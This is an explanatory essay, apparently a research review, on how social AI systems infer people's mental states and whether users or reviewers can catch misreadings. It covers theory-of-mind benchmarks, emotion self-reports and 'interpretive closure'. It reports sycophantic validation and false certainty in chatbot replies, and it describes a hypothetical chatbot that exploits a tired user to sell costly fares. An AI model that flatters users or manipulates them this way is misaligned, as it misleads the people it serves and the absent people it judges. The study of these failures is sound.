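# Whether people can detect AI errors about human minds, and what oversight of social AI requires

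## What social AI infers about people, and who could catch its mistakes

Social AI is any AI system whose usefulness depends on reading people's mental states and responding to them. Companion chatbots are the obvious example, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also does this when someone asks it how to answer an angry relative. The system has to infer what somebody feels, wants or means, and some of its inferences will be wrong. The user is usually the only person who could notice. It therefore matters whether users can tell when a system has misread someone, and whether noticing the error protects them.

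Under this definition, a system is social if people use it socially, whatever the product's label. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, used a similar definition in a survey of American adults. It counted people as "AI companion users" if they had used a general language model for any of seven purposes, including talking over their feelings, asking for advice about relationships or life choices, and romantic chat. It found that 27% of internet-using adults in the United States met this definition. The practice is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures are medians across countries, and Gallup used non-random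 online samples in 14 of the 16, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, so they are only rough estimates.

### One message, several readings

Suppose a travel chatbot proposes the same early flight for the third time, and the user types, "Fine, do what you want." If she is consenting, the chatbot should book the flight. If she is angry that it has ignored her twice, it should stop and ask what she would prefer. If she is now too tired to have a view, it should leave the decision until tomorrow.

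Whichever of these the chatbot chooses is a mental-state inference, a conclusion about what someone believes, wants, feels or intends, drawn from what they say or do. Such inferences rely on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees had this ability.

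Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the inference as a mapping from an observed action, A, to the mental state that caused it, M. On the classical account an observer holds a rough theory of how mental states produce actions and runs it backwards. Cognitive scientists have put that backward step in Bayesian form:

P(M | A) ∝ P(A | M) × P(M)

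The probability of a mental state, given the action, is proportional to how likely the state was beforehand multiplied by how likely someone in that state would be to take the action. In an invented example for the traveller, half of all users at this point in a booking are content to go ahead, a fifth are angry and three tenths are tired. Content users mostly write "yes" or "great", so only one in ten of them would reply in the traveller's words, compared with four in ten angry users and two in ten tired ones. Multiplying gives 0.05 for content, 0.08 for angry and 0.06 for tired, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 26%, 42% and 32%. Anger is the best single guess, but it has a 58% chance of being wrong.

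A system can therefore misread someone by inferring something false or by treating an inference as more certain than the evidence allows. A chatbot that replied "I can see you're angry with me" would have made the second mistake with this user even if she was angry.

Hu and colleagues ask what it would take for a language model to "have" theory of mind. They argue that researchers disagree largely because some ask whether a model gives the answers people give, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. Neither test is quite the right one for the people a model makes inferences about. A chatbot could interpret "Fine, do what you want" as most people would, by the same computation, and still be wrong about the woman who typed it.

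A system might infer many things besides anger and consent. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked from a list of seven kinds of mental state: intentions, beliefs, desires, emotions, knowledge, perspectives, and the meaning behind non-literal language such as sarcasm. They stress that these states are transient, which separates social AI from older personalisation that predicts what a customer will buy. A preference for window seats will probably last until next year, but exasperation with a chatbot may pass in ten minutes, so an inference that was correct at first can be wrong by the time the system acts on it.

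Wang and colleagues wrote six scenarios in which an AI system gets people wrong and asked 26 industry practitioners to repair them. In one, a trip planner proposes an itinerary to three friends. Two agree excitedly and the third stays quiet, but the planner books everything. In another, an exhausted man tells his companion chatbot that he has more work to do and adds a sarcastic "Kill me now!!" The chatbot calls the emergency services, and the police arrive at his door. The scenarios are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors happen, but they show that misreading a small cue can have large consequences.

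The practitioners' comments explain part of the difficulty. One said that words alone convey little, since people reading a text message have to guess at the tone. Another said that the same signal means different things from an introvert and an extrovert. A pair working on a scenario about broken china noted that the mother who shouts "this is why we can't have nice things" could be both upset at the loss and furious with herself. In the arithmetic above, the traveller's three possible states were mutually exclusive, which is a simplification, since she might well be tired, cross and willing to take the flight all at once.

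### Who is in a position to notice

If the chatbot books a flight she had not meant to agree to, three people might in principle catch the mistake: the person whose mind the system made an inference about, a user who asked about someone absent, and an outsider who reads the transcript afterwards. They can know different things, so a safeguard that suits one may be useless to another.

The traveller has the best evidence. She knows that she had stopped reading the options and typed the first thing that would end the exchange. Many users evidently form a view on whether a system reads them well, since 43% of the companion users in the Elon survey agreed that AI "understands me as a person". Researchers often treat a person's own report of her state as the standard of correctness, but it can be wrong, because people are sometimes unsure whether they are angry or just worn out. She also has to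 be able to see what the system inferred. She can see it in a booking confirmation, but may not notice it in a slightly altered tone or a reordered list of suggestions. Two practitioners in the study by Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the trip planner. They had designed it to infer from medical information that one traveller was reluctant, then realised that an honest explanation of the new itinerary would expose that inference. One of them said the AI "would have to lie in a way in order to be transparent".

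In another case, a user tells her brother that she will miss their mother's birthday, and he texts back, "Fine, do what you want." She pastes the message into a chatbot and asks what he means. The chatbot answers that he is angry and is trying to make her feel guilty. She knows things the chatbot does not, such as that he texts everybody like this and has been working nights. She does not know how he felt when he wrote the message, though, and because she is a party to the quarrel, the chatbot has only her side of it. Only her brother could settle the matter, but he is not in the conversation and will probably never hear about it, even though a wrong answer would harm him too.

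Such requests are an ordinary use of these systems. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also reports that 29% had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems at work.

An outside reviewer might be an employee of the developer, an independent auditor or a second AI model. Such reviewers have little to go on besides the text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that writers reported feeling with the labels that human annotators and language models assigned to their texts. Both groups often failed to identify the reported emotions, although the models did better than the humans in nearly every comparison. Human annotators did better when they were demographically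 similar to the writer, but telling the models about the writer's demographics helped only slightly. So if a reviewer disagrees with a chatbot about what "Fine, do what you want" meant, the reviewer is not obviously right, and a human reviewer may be a worse judge of the text alone than the model under review.

Unlike users, reviewers can be given access to many people's conversations and look for patterns. If a travel chatbot treats "fine" as consent ten thousand times and an unusually high share of those bookings are cancelled within an hour, the pattern suggests a fault, even if no one knows what any particular customer felt. Reviewers with the right access can also read the operator's instructions to the system, which is very important for addressing a problem unrelated to error.

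### When the reading is correct

The cases so far have been honest mistakes, in which the system misreads someone and acts on the result. Manipulation is a separate problem. Suppose the travel company has instructed its chatbot to sell expensive fares. The chatbot correctly infers that the user is tired and chooses that moment to show her the most expensive ticket, with a single button to accept, because tired people seldom compare prices. The company profits because the inference is accurate.

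In a survey, Nguyen points out that people use theory of mind to deceive and exploit one another as well as to get along, and warns that a model better at it could help tailor fraud and misinformation more closely to their targets. A model or its developer might also use the ability to build unearned trust, encourage emotional attachment, or exploit psychological vulnerabilities. Making models better at reading people would reduce honest misreadings, but it would therefore not by itself reduce manipulation and may well increase it.

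To catch a misreading, the user has to compare what the system concluded with what she knows about herself or her brother. To catch manipulation, she needs facts about the system: what its operator told it to do, who gains if she accepts, and what it would have offered her an hour earlier. In the case of the expensive ticket, the chatbot did understand her, and if she checks only for that, she may become less cautious. Both tasks depend on what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people use to judge whether a source and its claims deserve belief. Those checks would have to cover the source's motives as well as its accuracy.

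Some errors fall between deliberate deception and random mistakes. A chatbot whose training rewarded answers that users liked may wrongly agree with a user that her brother is being unreasonable. This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The error leans towards what she already thought, even if nobody set out to deceive her.

### The argument for relying on users

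Relying on users to catch these mistakes is appealing because they are already present in every conversation, they cost nothing, and no stranger has to read their private messages. Developers and regulators seldom spell out the reasoning in full, but a vigilant user is an adequate safeguard against misreading only if something like the following holds.

Premise 1: The user has access to facts that reveal the mistake.

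Premise 2: The user notices that these facts conflict with what the system has said or done.

Premise 3: Having noticed, the user trusts the system less.

Premise 4: Trusting it less, the user acts differently.

Conclusion: The user's vigilance prevents the mistake from doing much harm.

For manipulation the argument is the same, except that the facts in question must reveal the attempt to steer.

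Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold, as the case of the brother shows. The user may lack the facts, because only he knows what he felt. She may know that he always texts curtly but never check the chatbot's fluent explanation against that, and so miss the error. She may notice that the chatbot has misread him, but decide that she described the quarrel badly and think as highly of the chatbot as before. Or she may doubt the chatbot and still send the cold reply it drafted, because it is late and the draft is ready.

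The premise about trust also requires that trust fall by roughly the right amount. Researchers use the term "calibration" for the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. A user who concludes from one bad guess about her brother that the chatbot is worthless has reacted to the error, but she may then ignore good advice.

The steps form a chain, so their failures compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, all four would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% figure is arbitrary, and the true rates surely vary with the person and the situation. But because later steps can still fail, an experiment in which people spot a system's errors is evidence for the noticing step alone, and gives little indication of whether the same people would then stop following the system's advice.

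A user also does not need all four steps to be safe. Someone who habitually calls her brother before answering a difficult text from him will avoid the harm even if she never notices the chatbot's error or trusts it less, because he can tell her what he meant.

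## Mistakes that can be checked against a known answer or the person's own report

To measure how often people notice a chatbot misreading someone's mind, researchers first have to decide which readings are wrong. They have mostly done this in one of two ways. Some write a story whose facts determine what a character believes, and check the system's answers against the story. Others ask the person being read and treat her answer as correct. A system can do very well by the first method and still treat people wrongly, and the second relies on people knowing their own minds.

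### Stories that fix the answer

The model for such stories is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner devised for children in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look. The answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who says "the box" has answered from what he knows. The test requires Sally's belief to be false, because if the marble had stayed in the basket, the child could have answered correctly without considering her beliefs.

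Leading language models now often pass short versions of this test, according to Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, although earlier studies found that small changes to the wording could make them fail. Researchers now use longer stories with more characters and conversation, on which models still do worse than people. It is unclear how much these errors have to do with beliefs. A model might misread who was in the kitchen, or lose track of which cupboard holds the biscuits, and so give a wrong answer about what someone believes.

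To separate these causes, Yi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translate each story into a formal list of events. An ordinary program then worked out what each character had seen and heard at every point, and GPT-4o answered the question using that record. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on questions about household activity, and from 42% to 89% on those about several people acting and talking. The researchers inspected 40 of the remaining errors by hand and found that 13 came from a faulty record and 27 from failures to reason correctly about beliefs and goals. The distinction matters to a developer trying to fix the errors, but less to the people involved, since a chatbot that forgets the brother has left the family group chat will misjudge what he knows, however well it reasons about beliefs.

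### Naming a belief and using it

The classic task asks one question about one belief. A social AI also has to use the beliefs it infers, when it predicts what someone will do or tells a user whether someone behaved badly. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built 1,147 two-sentence stories to test naming and using separately. In one of them a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

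1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story never says that Mary is unaware, so a reader has to infer it by realizing that nobody can see through the can. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers approved, so the "known answer" rests on the checkers' shared common sense.

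The first question tests explicit theory of mind and the other two test applied theory of mind. The explicit-to-applied gap is a model's accuracy on the explicit questions minus its accuracy on the applied ones. In October, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, reported these accuracies for three fairly small models that anyone can download:

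| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Llama averages 27.5% on the two applied questions, a gap of 71.9 percentage points. GPT-oss-20B always answered correctly when asked whether a character knew the hidden fact, yet it condemned the character's ordinary action in 97% of the stories. Scores so far below chance can't come from guessing. Most likely, the model judges Mary by what the story has told the reader, much as the child answers "the box". Saxena and colleagues found this pattern when they reviewed the errors.

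Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and GPT-5 scored 98.5% on mental states, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on behaviour, with 84.1%, and scored 59.5% on judgement. Telling a model to think step by step did not reliably fix the problem. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. After lengthy reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would put safety first, keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour could not know about the snake.

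Reminding a model of its own answer worked better. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its answer to the mental-state question, its accuracy on judgement rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 15.3% to 42.2%. Saxena and colleagues found that a reminder more than doubled Llama's score on behaviour, to 63.2%, but brought judgement only to 34.0%. Showing Llama one worked example instead of a reminder raised behaviour to 66.0% but cut judgement to 14.0%. A developer who measured only behaviour would have missed the drop in judgement.

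The gap also varies with the test. On a different set of stories about several characters, Saxena and colleagues found gaps ranging from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On another set, which follows changing mental states over five scenes, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. The tests define explicit and applied questions differently, and their questions differ in difficulty, so no single figure describes the gap. We can't infer from a model's high score for naming mental states how well it will use them.

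### Real dialogue and shared scenes

Two-sentence stories are very different from the conversations people have with or about each other. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two tasks, using transcripts of counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first, a model read part of a dialogue and picked, from four options, what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how far the speaker trusted the other person. In the second, it was given only a written profile of those six states and picked, from four options, the continuation of the dialogue that fitted them best.

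Every model did significantly better at naming states than at forecasting from them in every setting (42 of 42 comparisons). GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on naming and 15% to 17% on forecasting, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the best forecaster, at 80% to 87%. When Mistral 24B was given Gemini's written reasoning, its score on the counselling items rose from 6% to 60%, but GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%.

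The forecasting scores probably exaggerate the practical problem. Chatbots seldom have to predict a conversation they can't see, and Yadav and colleagues had made the wrong options resemble the right one. When they replaced those options with unrelated snippets of dialogue, the other 13 models gained between 44 and 83 points. A professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 hard items in a sample, so the task is solvable.

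The answer key for naming states is also weaker than the one in Mary's case. GPT-4o wrote the options and human checkers approved them, but nobody asked the speakers. Lay participants who tried the task scored 24% to 32%, close to guessing. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the effort of following long, specialised dialogues. That may be right, but we still don't know whether the key matches what the speakers had in mind or only what a language model and its checkers found plausible.

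Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, avoided that difficulty by using a scene whose geometry determines the correct answer. They gave nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a version of the Director Task from psychology. The image shows coloured blocks on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides the largest block from him, so if he says to move the largest block, he must mean the medium-sized one, the largest he can see.

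Without written reasoning, the models chose the hidden block on 78% of trials, which psychologists call an egocentric error. They identified the blocks the director could see 71% of the time, but chose the correct block to move 12% of the time. Seven of the nine never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. Zhang and colleagues reran the test with seven of the models, using scenes where the block that looked right from the model's own side was the correct one. Each got at least 11 out of 12, so trouble seeing the blocks does not explain the earlier errors.

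Several models improved when they reasoned in writing, or when a prompt made them list what the director could see before they chose. With the list prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct out of 12 scenes and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, though GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Twelve scenes is a small sample, and people make this kind of error too. In the human studies that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, adults' accuracy fell by about 44 points between saying what the director could see and acting on it, while the models' fell by 59.

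These results mean that a reviewer can miss a chatbot's errors by checking only what it says people know. Suppose a user has lost her job and tells the chatbot that her brother doesn't know. The brother then suggests an expensive restaurant for their mother's birthday. If she asks whether he knows about the job, the chatbot correctly answers no. But it then tells her that his suggestion was thoughtless, given her situation, and drafts a cold refusal. A reviewer who checks only the answer about what he knows will find nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who checked only GPT-oss-20B's answers about awareness in all 1,147 stories would have found no errors and missed about 1,110 wrong judgements.

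The reviewer therefore has to check whether the advice, the draft or the booking makes sense given what each person knew at the time. This is slower, and a second AI model doing the check may have the same gap. The user is in a similar position. When a chatbot has just correctly described what her brother doesn't know, she has some reason to trust the judgement that follows.

### Asking the person

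The obvious way to find out what the traveller meant when she typed "Fine, do what you want" is to ask her, since no story determines the answer. Her own report is the second standard of correctness.

Li and colleagues tested how closely outsiders match such reports. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who supplied 729 of their own posts and marked all the emotions each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then tried to reproduce the author's choices for each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

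The main score was F1, which combines two proportions. Take joy. Precision is the share of the posts an annotator marked as joyful that the authors had marked as joyful too. Recall is the share of the authors' joyful posts that the annotator found. F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the authors mark joy on 100 posts and an annotator marks it on 150, with 50 posts in common, then precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all the labels, F1 averaged 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for annotators demographically similar to the author and 0.28 for dissimilar ones. The models scored higher than the similar annotators because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked, with recall of 0.50 against 0.29. Their labels were no more likely to be right, with precision of 0.38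 for both.

Li and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. Grief is rare in social media posts, so two people who almost never tick it will agree about it most of the time without any insight. Kappa takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two people agree on 88% of posts when chance alone would produce 80% agreement, kappa is 0.40. The scores of people and models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

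Annotators did well when the author had written "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when the wording gave few clues to the author's emotions, as when an owner labelled a post introducing a pet dove with love, excitement and optimism. Reddit replies were hard to judge without the rest of the thread. Some authors had chosen "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional to everybody else.

Newer comparisons give broadly similar results. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 authors and had readers judge 1,440 of them. With only six emotions to choose from, individual readers scored an F1 of 0.47, and a majority vote of three readers scored 0.48. A model trained on the other posts reached 0.51, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model without that training, reached 0.49. These figures can't be compared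 directly with Li's because the list of emotions was shorter.

Bagdon and colleagues also found that readers matched one another (0.57) better than they matched the post's author. The difference was large for joy (0.82 against 0.58). Agreement between two reviewers therefore doesn't guarantee that they have read a user correctly, because they may share an impression that she would reject. Readers did better when they had understood the event behind the post, but a reviewer usually doesn't know what a user knows about the events in her own life.

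Voices help less than one might expect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own feelings with ratings by observers and by models, on a measure where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no relation. In unscripted monologues, both observers and models scored about zero on how calm or excited the speakers had felt. On how positive or negative they had felt, GPT-oss-20B, working from transcripts, scored 0.34 overall and 0.8 for the monologues that mattered most to the speaker personally, although GPT-oss-20B was also used to select those monologues. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which may do better, though even they can't recover a feeling that left no trace in the words or the voice.

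### How far to trust a self-report

Self-reports may not measure what a researcher cares about. In Li and colleagues' study, people ticked boxes for what their own posts expressed, which need not be what they felt, since someone can write a cheerful message on a miserable day. Bagdon and colleagues asked about the two separately. A study that asks about only one may count a system as wrong for detecting the other. Some people in Li and colleagues' study also seem to have ticked boxes carelessly, but the researchers kept the suspicious labels because nobody else can verify what a writer felt.

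When speakers are asked to rate themselves may matter too. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, speakers rated themselves as soon as they had finished. In a second set of recordings, they rated themselves later, after watching the video. Speakers and observers agreed far more in the second set, at 0.56 for how calm or excited the speakers were and 0.78 for how positive or negative, compared with −0.04 and 0.30 in the monologues. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the delay is the likely reason, since a person watching herself on video uses much the same evidence as an observer. But the second set consisted of acted scenes, which may have made the emotions more obvious. If the delay explains even part of the difference, a speaker could honestly rate the same moment differently at different times, and a system could match only one of those ratings.

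The emotional tone of what people write may not be a reliable substitute for their own report of how they feel. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a pilot trial of a chatbot for teaching mindfulness skills. The tone of participants' writing improved more with this chatbot than with a general one, but their own mood ratings, given by choosing an emoji, did not differ significantly between the two. A pilot can easily miss a real difference in mood. Still, a developer who had measured only tone might have claimed that the specialised chatbot made people feel better, which the participants' own ratings did not establish.

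People can also be sincerely mistaken. Someone may deny for a week that she is jealous of a colleague and then realise that she was. She may also be undecided, or there may be no settled answer for her to report. Her report may even come from the system being tested, if she has accepted a chatbot's confident suggestion about what she feels. Researchers can reduce some of these problems by asking promptly, allowing "I'm not sure" as an answer and asking again later. Some error will remain, so a mismatch between the system's reading and the person's report is good evidence of a misreading but not proof.

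### Who has the final say

When a system and a person disagree about what she feels, and either could be wrong, somebody's reading still has to prevail. Supporters of "affective sovereignty" hold that the person should have the final say on what her own emotion means. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) credits an earlier version of this view to Kim, who based it on autonomy and dignity. Inoshita thinks this leaves open why an emotion detector shouldn't take over once it becomes good enough, and answers that measurement can never give a detector that authority.

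The first premise is that, for measurement, the meaning of an emotional expression is the distribution of labels that randomly chosen members of a population would give it if all were given the same instructions.

Premise 2: Part of that spread remains however many people are asked, because they really do read the expression differently.

Premise 3: A system that outputs one confident label has not recovered that spread.

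Premise 4: If a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as settling that quantity.

A person has the best access to the context that gives her emotion its meaning, and a false label imposed from outside can distort how she understands herself.

Conclusion: The final say belongs to her.

An example illustrates the mathematics behind the second and third premises. Suppose half the population would label the traveller's message "angry" and half "tired". One measure of ambiguity, the Gini–Simpson index, is the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree, which here is 0.5. If a researcher asks only two people, they will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving an estimate of 0.5. The average estimate is therefore 0.25, half the true value. Small panels make emotions look clearer than they are, and a system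 trained or tested on such panels may look more authoritative than it should. Inoshita defends the fourth premise by comparison with a kitchen scale marked in grams, which nobody should use to settle a difference of half a gram.

The most serious objection is that the person's reading of her own emotions is unreliable too. Inoshita relies partly on constructivist theories, which hold that people assemble emotions from context, memory and concepts, so there is no finished inner fact for anyone to read. If that undermines the machine's authority, it should also undermine the person's. Inoshita replies that the person's authority is procedural. She has the final say because she is responsible for making sense of her own life, whether or not she observes it accurately. In the same way, a patient may refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon.

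This reply preserves her right to the final say but gives up her report as a standard of accuracy. Her word may be final because the decision is hers, but that doesn't make it true, so a researcher can't cite affective sovereignty as a reason for scoring models against self-reports. The appeal to measurement also supports less than Inoshita claims. The spread of labels describes how other people would read her, and she has no better access to that than a machine does. A large enough panel could estimate the spread quite closely, but it couldn't turn the spread into a single correct label. The first four premises therefore give a good reason to distrust a confident label, but only the fifth gives her the decision, and it rests on ethical grounds fairly close to Kim's.

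The norm is still sensible for most of what a chatbot does. If the traveller says she is tired and not angry, the chatbot should accept this and act on it, since arguing would gain nothing and might make her angry. Safety is a harder case. The man who typed "Kill me now!!" would have truthfully told the police that he was joking, but someone in real danger may say the same. If every such denial were final, no one could act on strong evidence against it.

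The norm also depends on someone being able to ask the person. When the person is absent, as the brother is, a chatbot can respect his final say only by offering its interpretation as a guess and suggesting that the user ask him.

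## False certainty when the evidence does not settle what someone meant

An employee tells a chatbot that her supervisor has seemed cold in their last two meetings without saying why, and asks whether she is overthinking it. He may be unhappy with her work, he may have had bad news about the budget, or he may have been no colder than usual and she noticed only because she was already anxious. Her account fits all three explanations, so a chatbot that replies "He's under pressure from above, it's nothing to do with you" has chosen one without grounds.

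In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) call this "interpretive closure", which means settling on one reading when the evidence supports several. As in the traveller's case, it is a mistake even when the guess is right. Suppose 100 employees could truthfully send this message, and 40 of their supervisors are displeased with them. A chatbot that tells all 100 "he's displeased" will be right 40 times, but it has no better evidence in those 40 cases than in the other 60.

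The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows what the false certainty costs. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

If the chatbot says every time that the supervisor is certainly displeased, it scores 0 in 40 cases and 1 in 60, an average of 0.60. If it says "40% likely" every time, it scores 0.36 in 40 cases and 0.16 in 60, an average of 0.24. But in the 40 cases where the supervisor is displeased, the overconfident answer gets the better (lower) score. The employee sees only her own case, so if she later learns that the guess was right, she will probably credit the chatbot with insight.

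### How a reply settles the question

Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces and friendships, including one about a cold supervisor. In each, the other person's behaviour could be read in several ways, nobody could check their intention at the time, and the choice of reading affected how the user would see the relationship or what she would do next. They sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and got 72 replies. They counted a reply as preserving uncertainty only if it acknowledged that the matter was unresolved, did not settle on one reading, and gave no advice that assumed one. They report that 9 of the 72 replies (12.5%) preserved uncertainty.

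The simplest way to treat the question as settled is to give only one explanation, as 29 replies did. Twenty of these built on the user's hunch. One prompt described a woman who had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, and Gemini took the laughter as a sign of "a strong possibility she's interested". The other nine replaced the user's hunch with a different explanation, stated just as firmly. For example, Claude told a student who feared a teacher's low opinion that the student was "probably reading too much into it".

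Hedged wording can have the same effect, and Yuan and colleagues found it in 63 replies. An invented reply to the employee might read: "It's hard to know for sure, but it sounds as though he may be under pressure, and managers can seem distant when they're stretched." Almost every clause contains a hedge, but stress is the only explanation offered, so she will probably leave believing it. To preserve uncertainty, the chatbot would also have to mention other possible explanations.

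Advice can assume an interpretation without stating it. "Give him some space until things calm down" assumes that the supervisor is stressed, while "ask him what you did wrong" assumes that he is displeased. Neither states a claim about him, so an employee looking for claims to dispute won't find one. Yuan and colleagues also counted such advice in 63 replies, including all 18 about workplaces. Advice to ask him how he thinks the project is going avoids this problem, because it makes sense under any of the three explanations.

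Yuan and colleagues seem to have coded advice too strictly in at least one case. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended a direct but gentle conversation. They treated the recommendation as closure, but talking to the friend is also how the user would find out. Their count of nine open replies, however, looks too high by their own criterion, because it includes every reply without presumptive advice. All 24 of Gemini's replies and 23 of GPT-4o's contained such advice, and 22 of Claude's hedged but still reached one conclusion, so at most three replies can have avoided every kind of closure. The 40% of replies that presented a single story are the clearest cases, though that figure also depends on one person's judgement.

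The first author did the coding, in discussion with the team, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between coders. The researchers instructed the models to help someone "interpret" an ambiguous situation, which invites an interpretation. They collected the replies in March 2025, so the results describe a pattern in older models and can't show how often current chatbots do this.

The pattern also appears in later records of real use, which suggests that the prompts alone don't produce it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for ones that might distort a user's beliefs. Severe cases were rare, at 0.076%. Among moderate and severe cases, the distortion was most often about what other people thought or felt. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by "false precision",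 meaning detail about things nobody could know. In one group of conversations about romance, Claude supplied probabilities and told users to wait three to four hours before replying.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes milder cases from the following spring. Claude sometimes helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness, or agreed that an absent person was in the wrong after hearing one side. A classifier found sycophancy in 25% of relationship guidance conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios. In a test that continued old sycophantic conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. This is real progress on flattery, but it may not reduce false certainty. The classifier scored responses better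 for pushing back and speaking frankly, and a chatbot that firmly tells the employee she is imagining things does both.

### Who tells the story

Half of the prompts that Yuan and colleagues wrote were in the first person ("my supervisor") and half described a comparable situation from outside ("a student says their teacher"). Models built on the hunch in the prompt in 13 of 36 first-person replies and 7 of 36 third-person ones. They replaced it with another confident story in 3 first-person replies and 6 third-person ones. With so few replies, these differences could easily be due to chance. The questions also differed in the examples given. The first-person employee asked whether she was overthinking things, while the third-person prompt ended with a more open question about what might be going on.

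A more controlled test supports a small effect of first-person wording. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reworded each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, in 11 other ways. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied more sycophantically to "I believe" than to "the user believes". Whether the user asked or asserted mattered much more. Assertions scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than questions, which drew almost none, and the replies grew more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain.

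The effect also appears when a question has a right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models exam questions together with a wrong answer that someone supposedly believed. The models endorsed the wrong answer more often after "I believe" than after "They believe". Grammatical person can also affect sympathy. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that some models judged distressing situations less unpleasant and less unfair when the situations were posed in the third person.

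A chatbot might therefore tell the employee that her supervisor is treating her badly, but tell a colleague who asks on her behalf that he is probably just busy. The evidence about him is the same, so the difference must come from the wording. But switching to the third person would not solve her problem. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 31 of the 36 third-person replies still gave advice that assumed a particular interpretation, and 30 hedged but leaned towards one conclusion. Asking instead of asserting would not be enough either, since the prompts they quote were already questions. Both changes make the chatbot less likely to agree with the user, but it can disagree and still be too certain.

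### More commitment without more evidence

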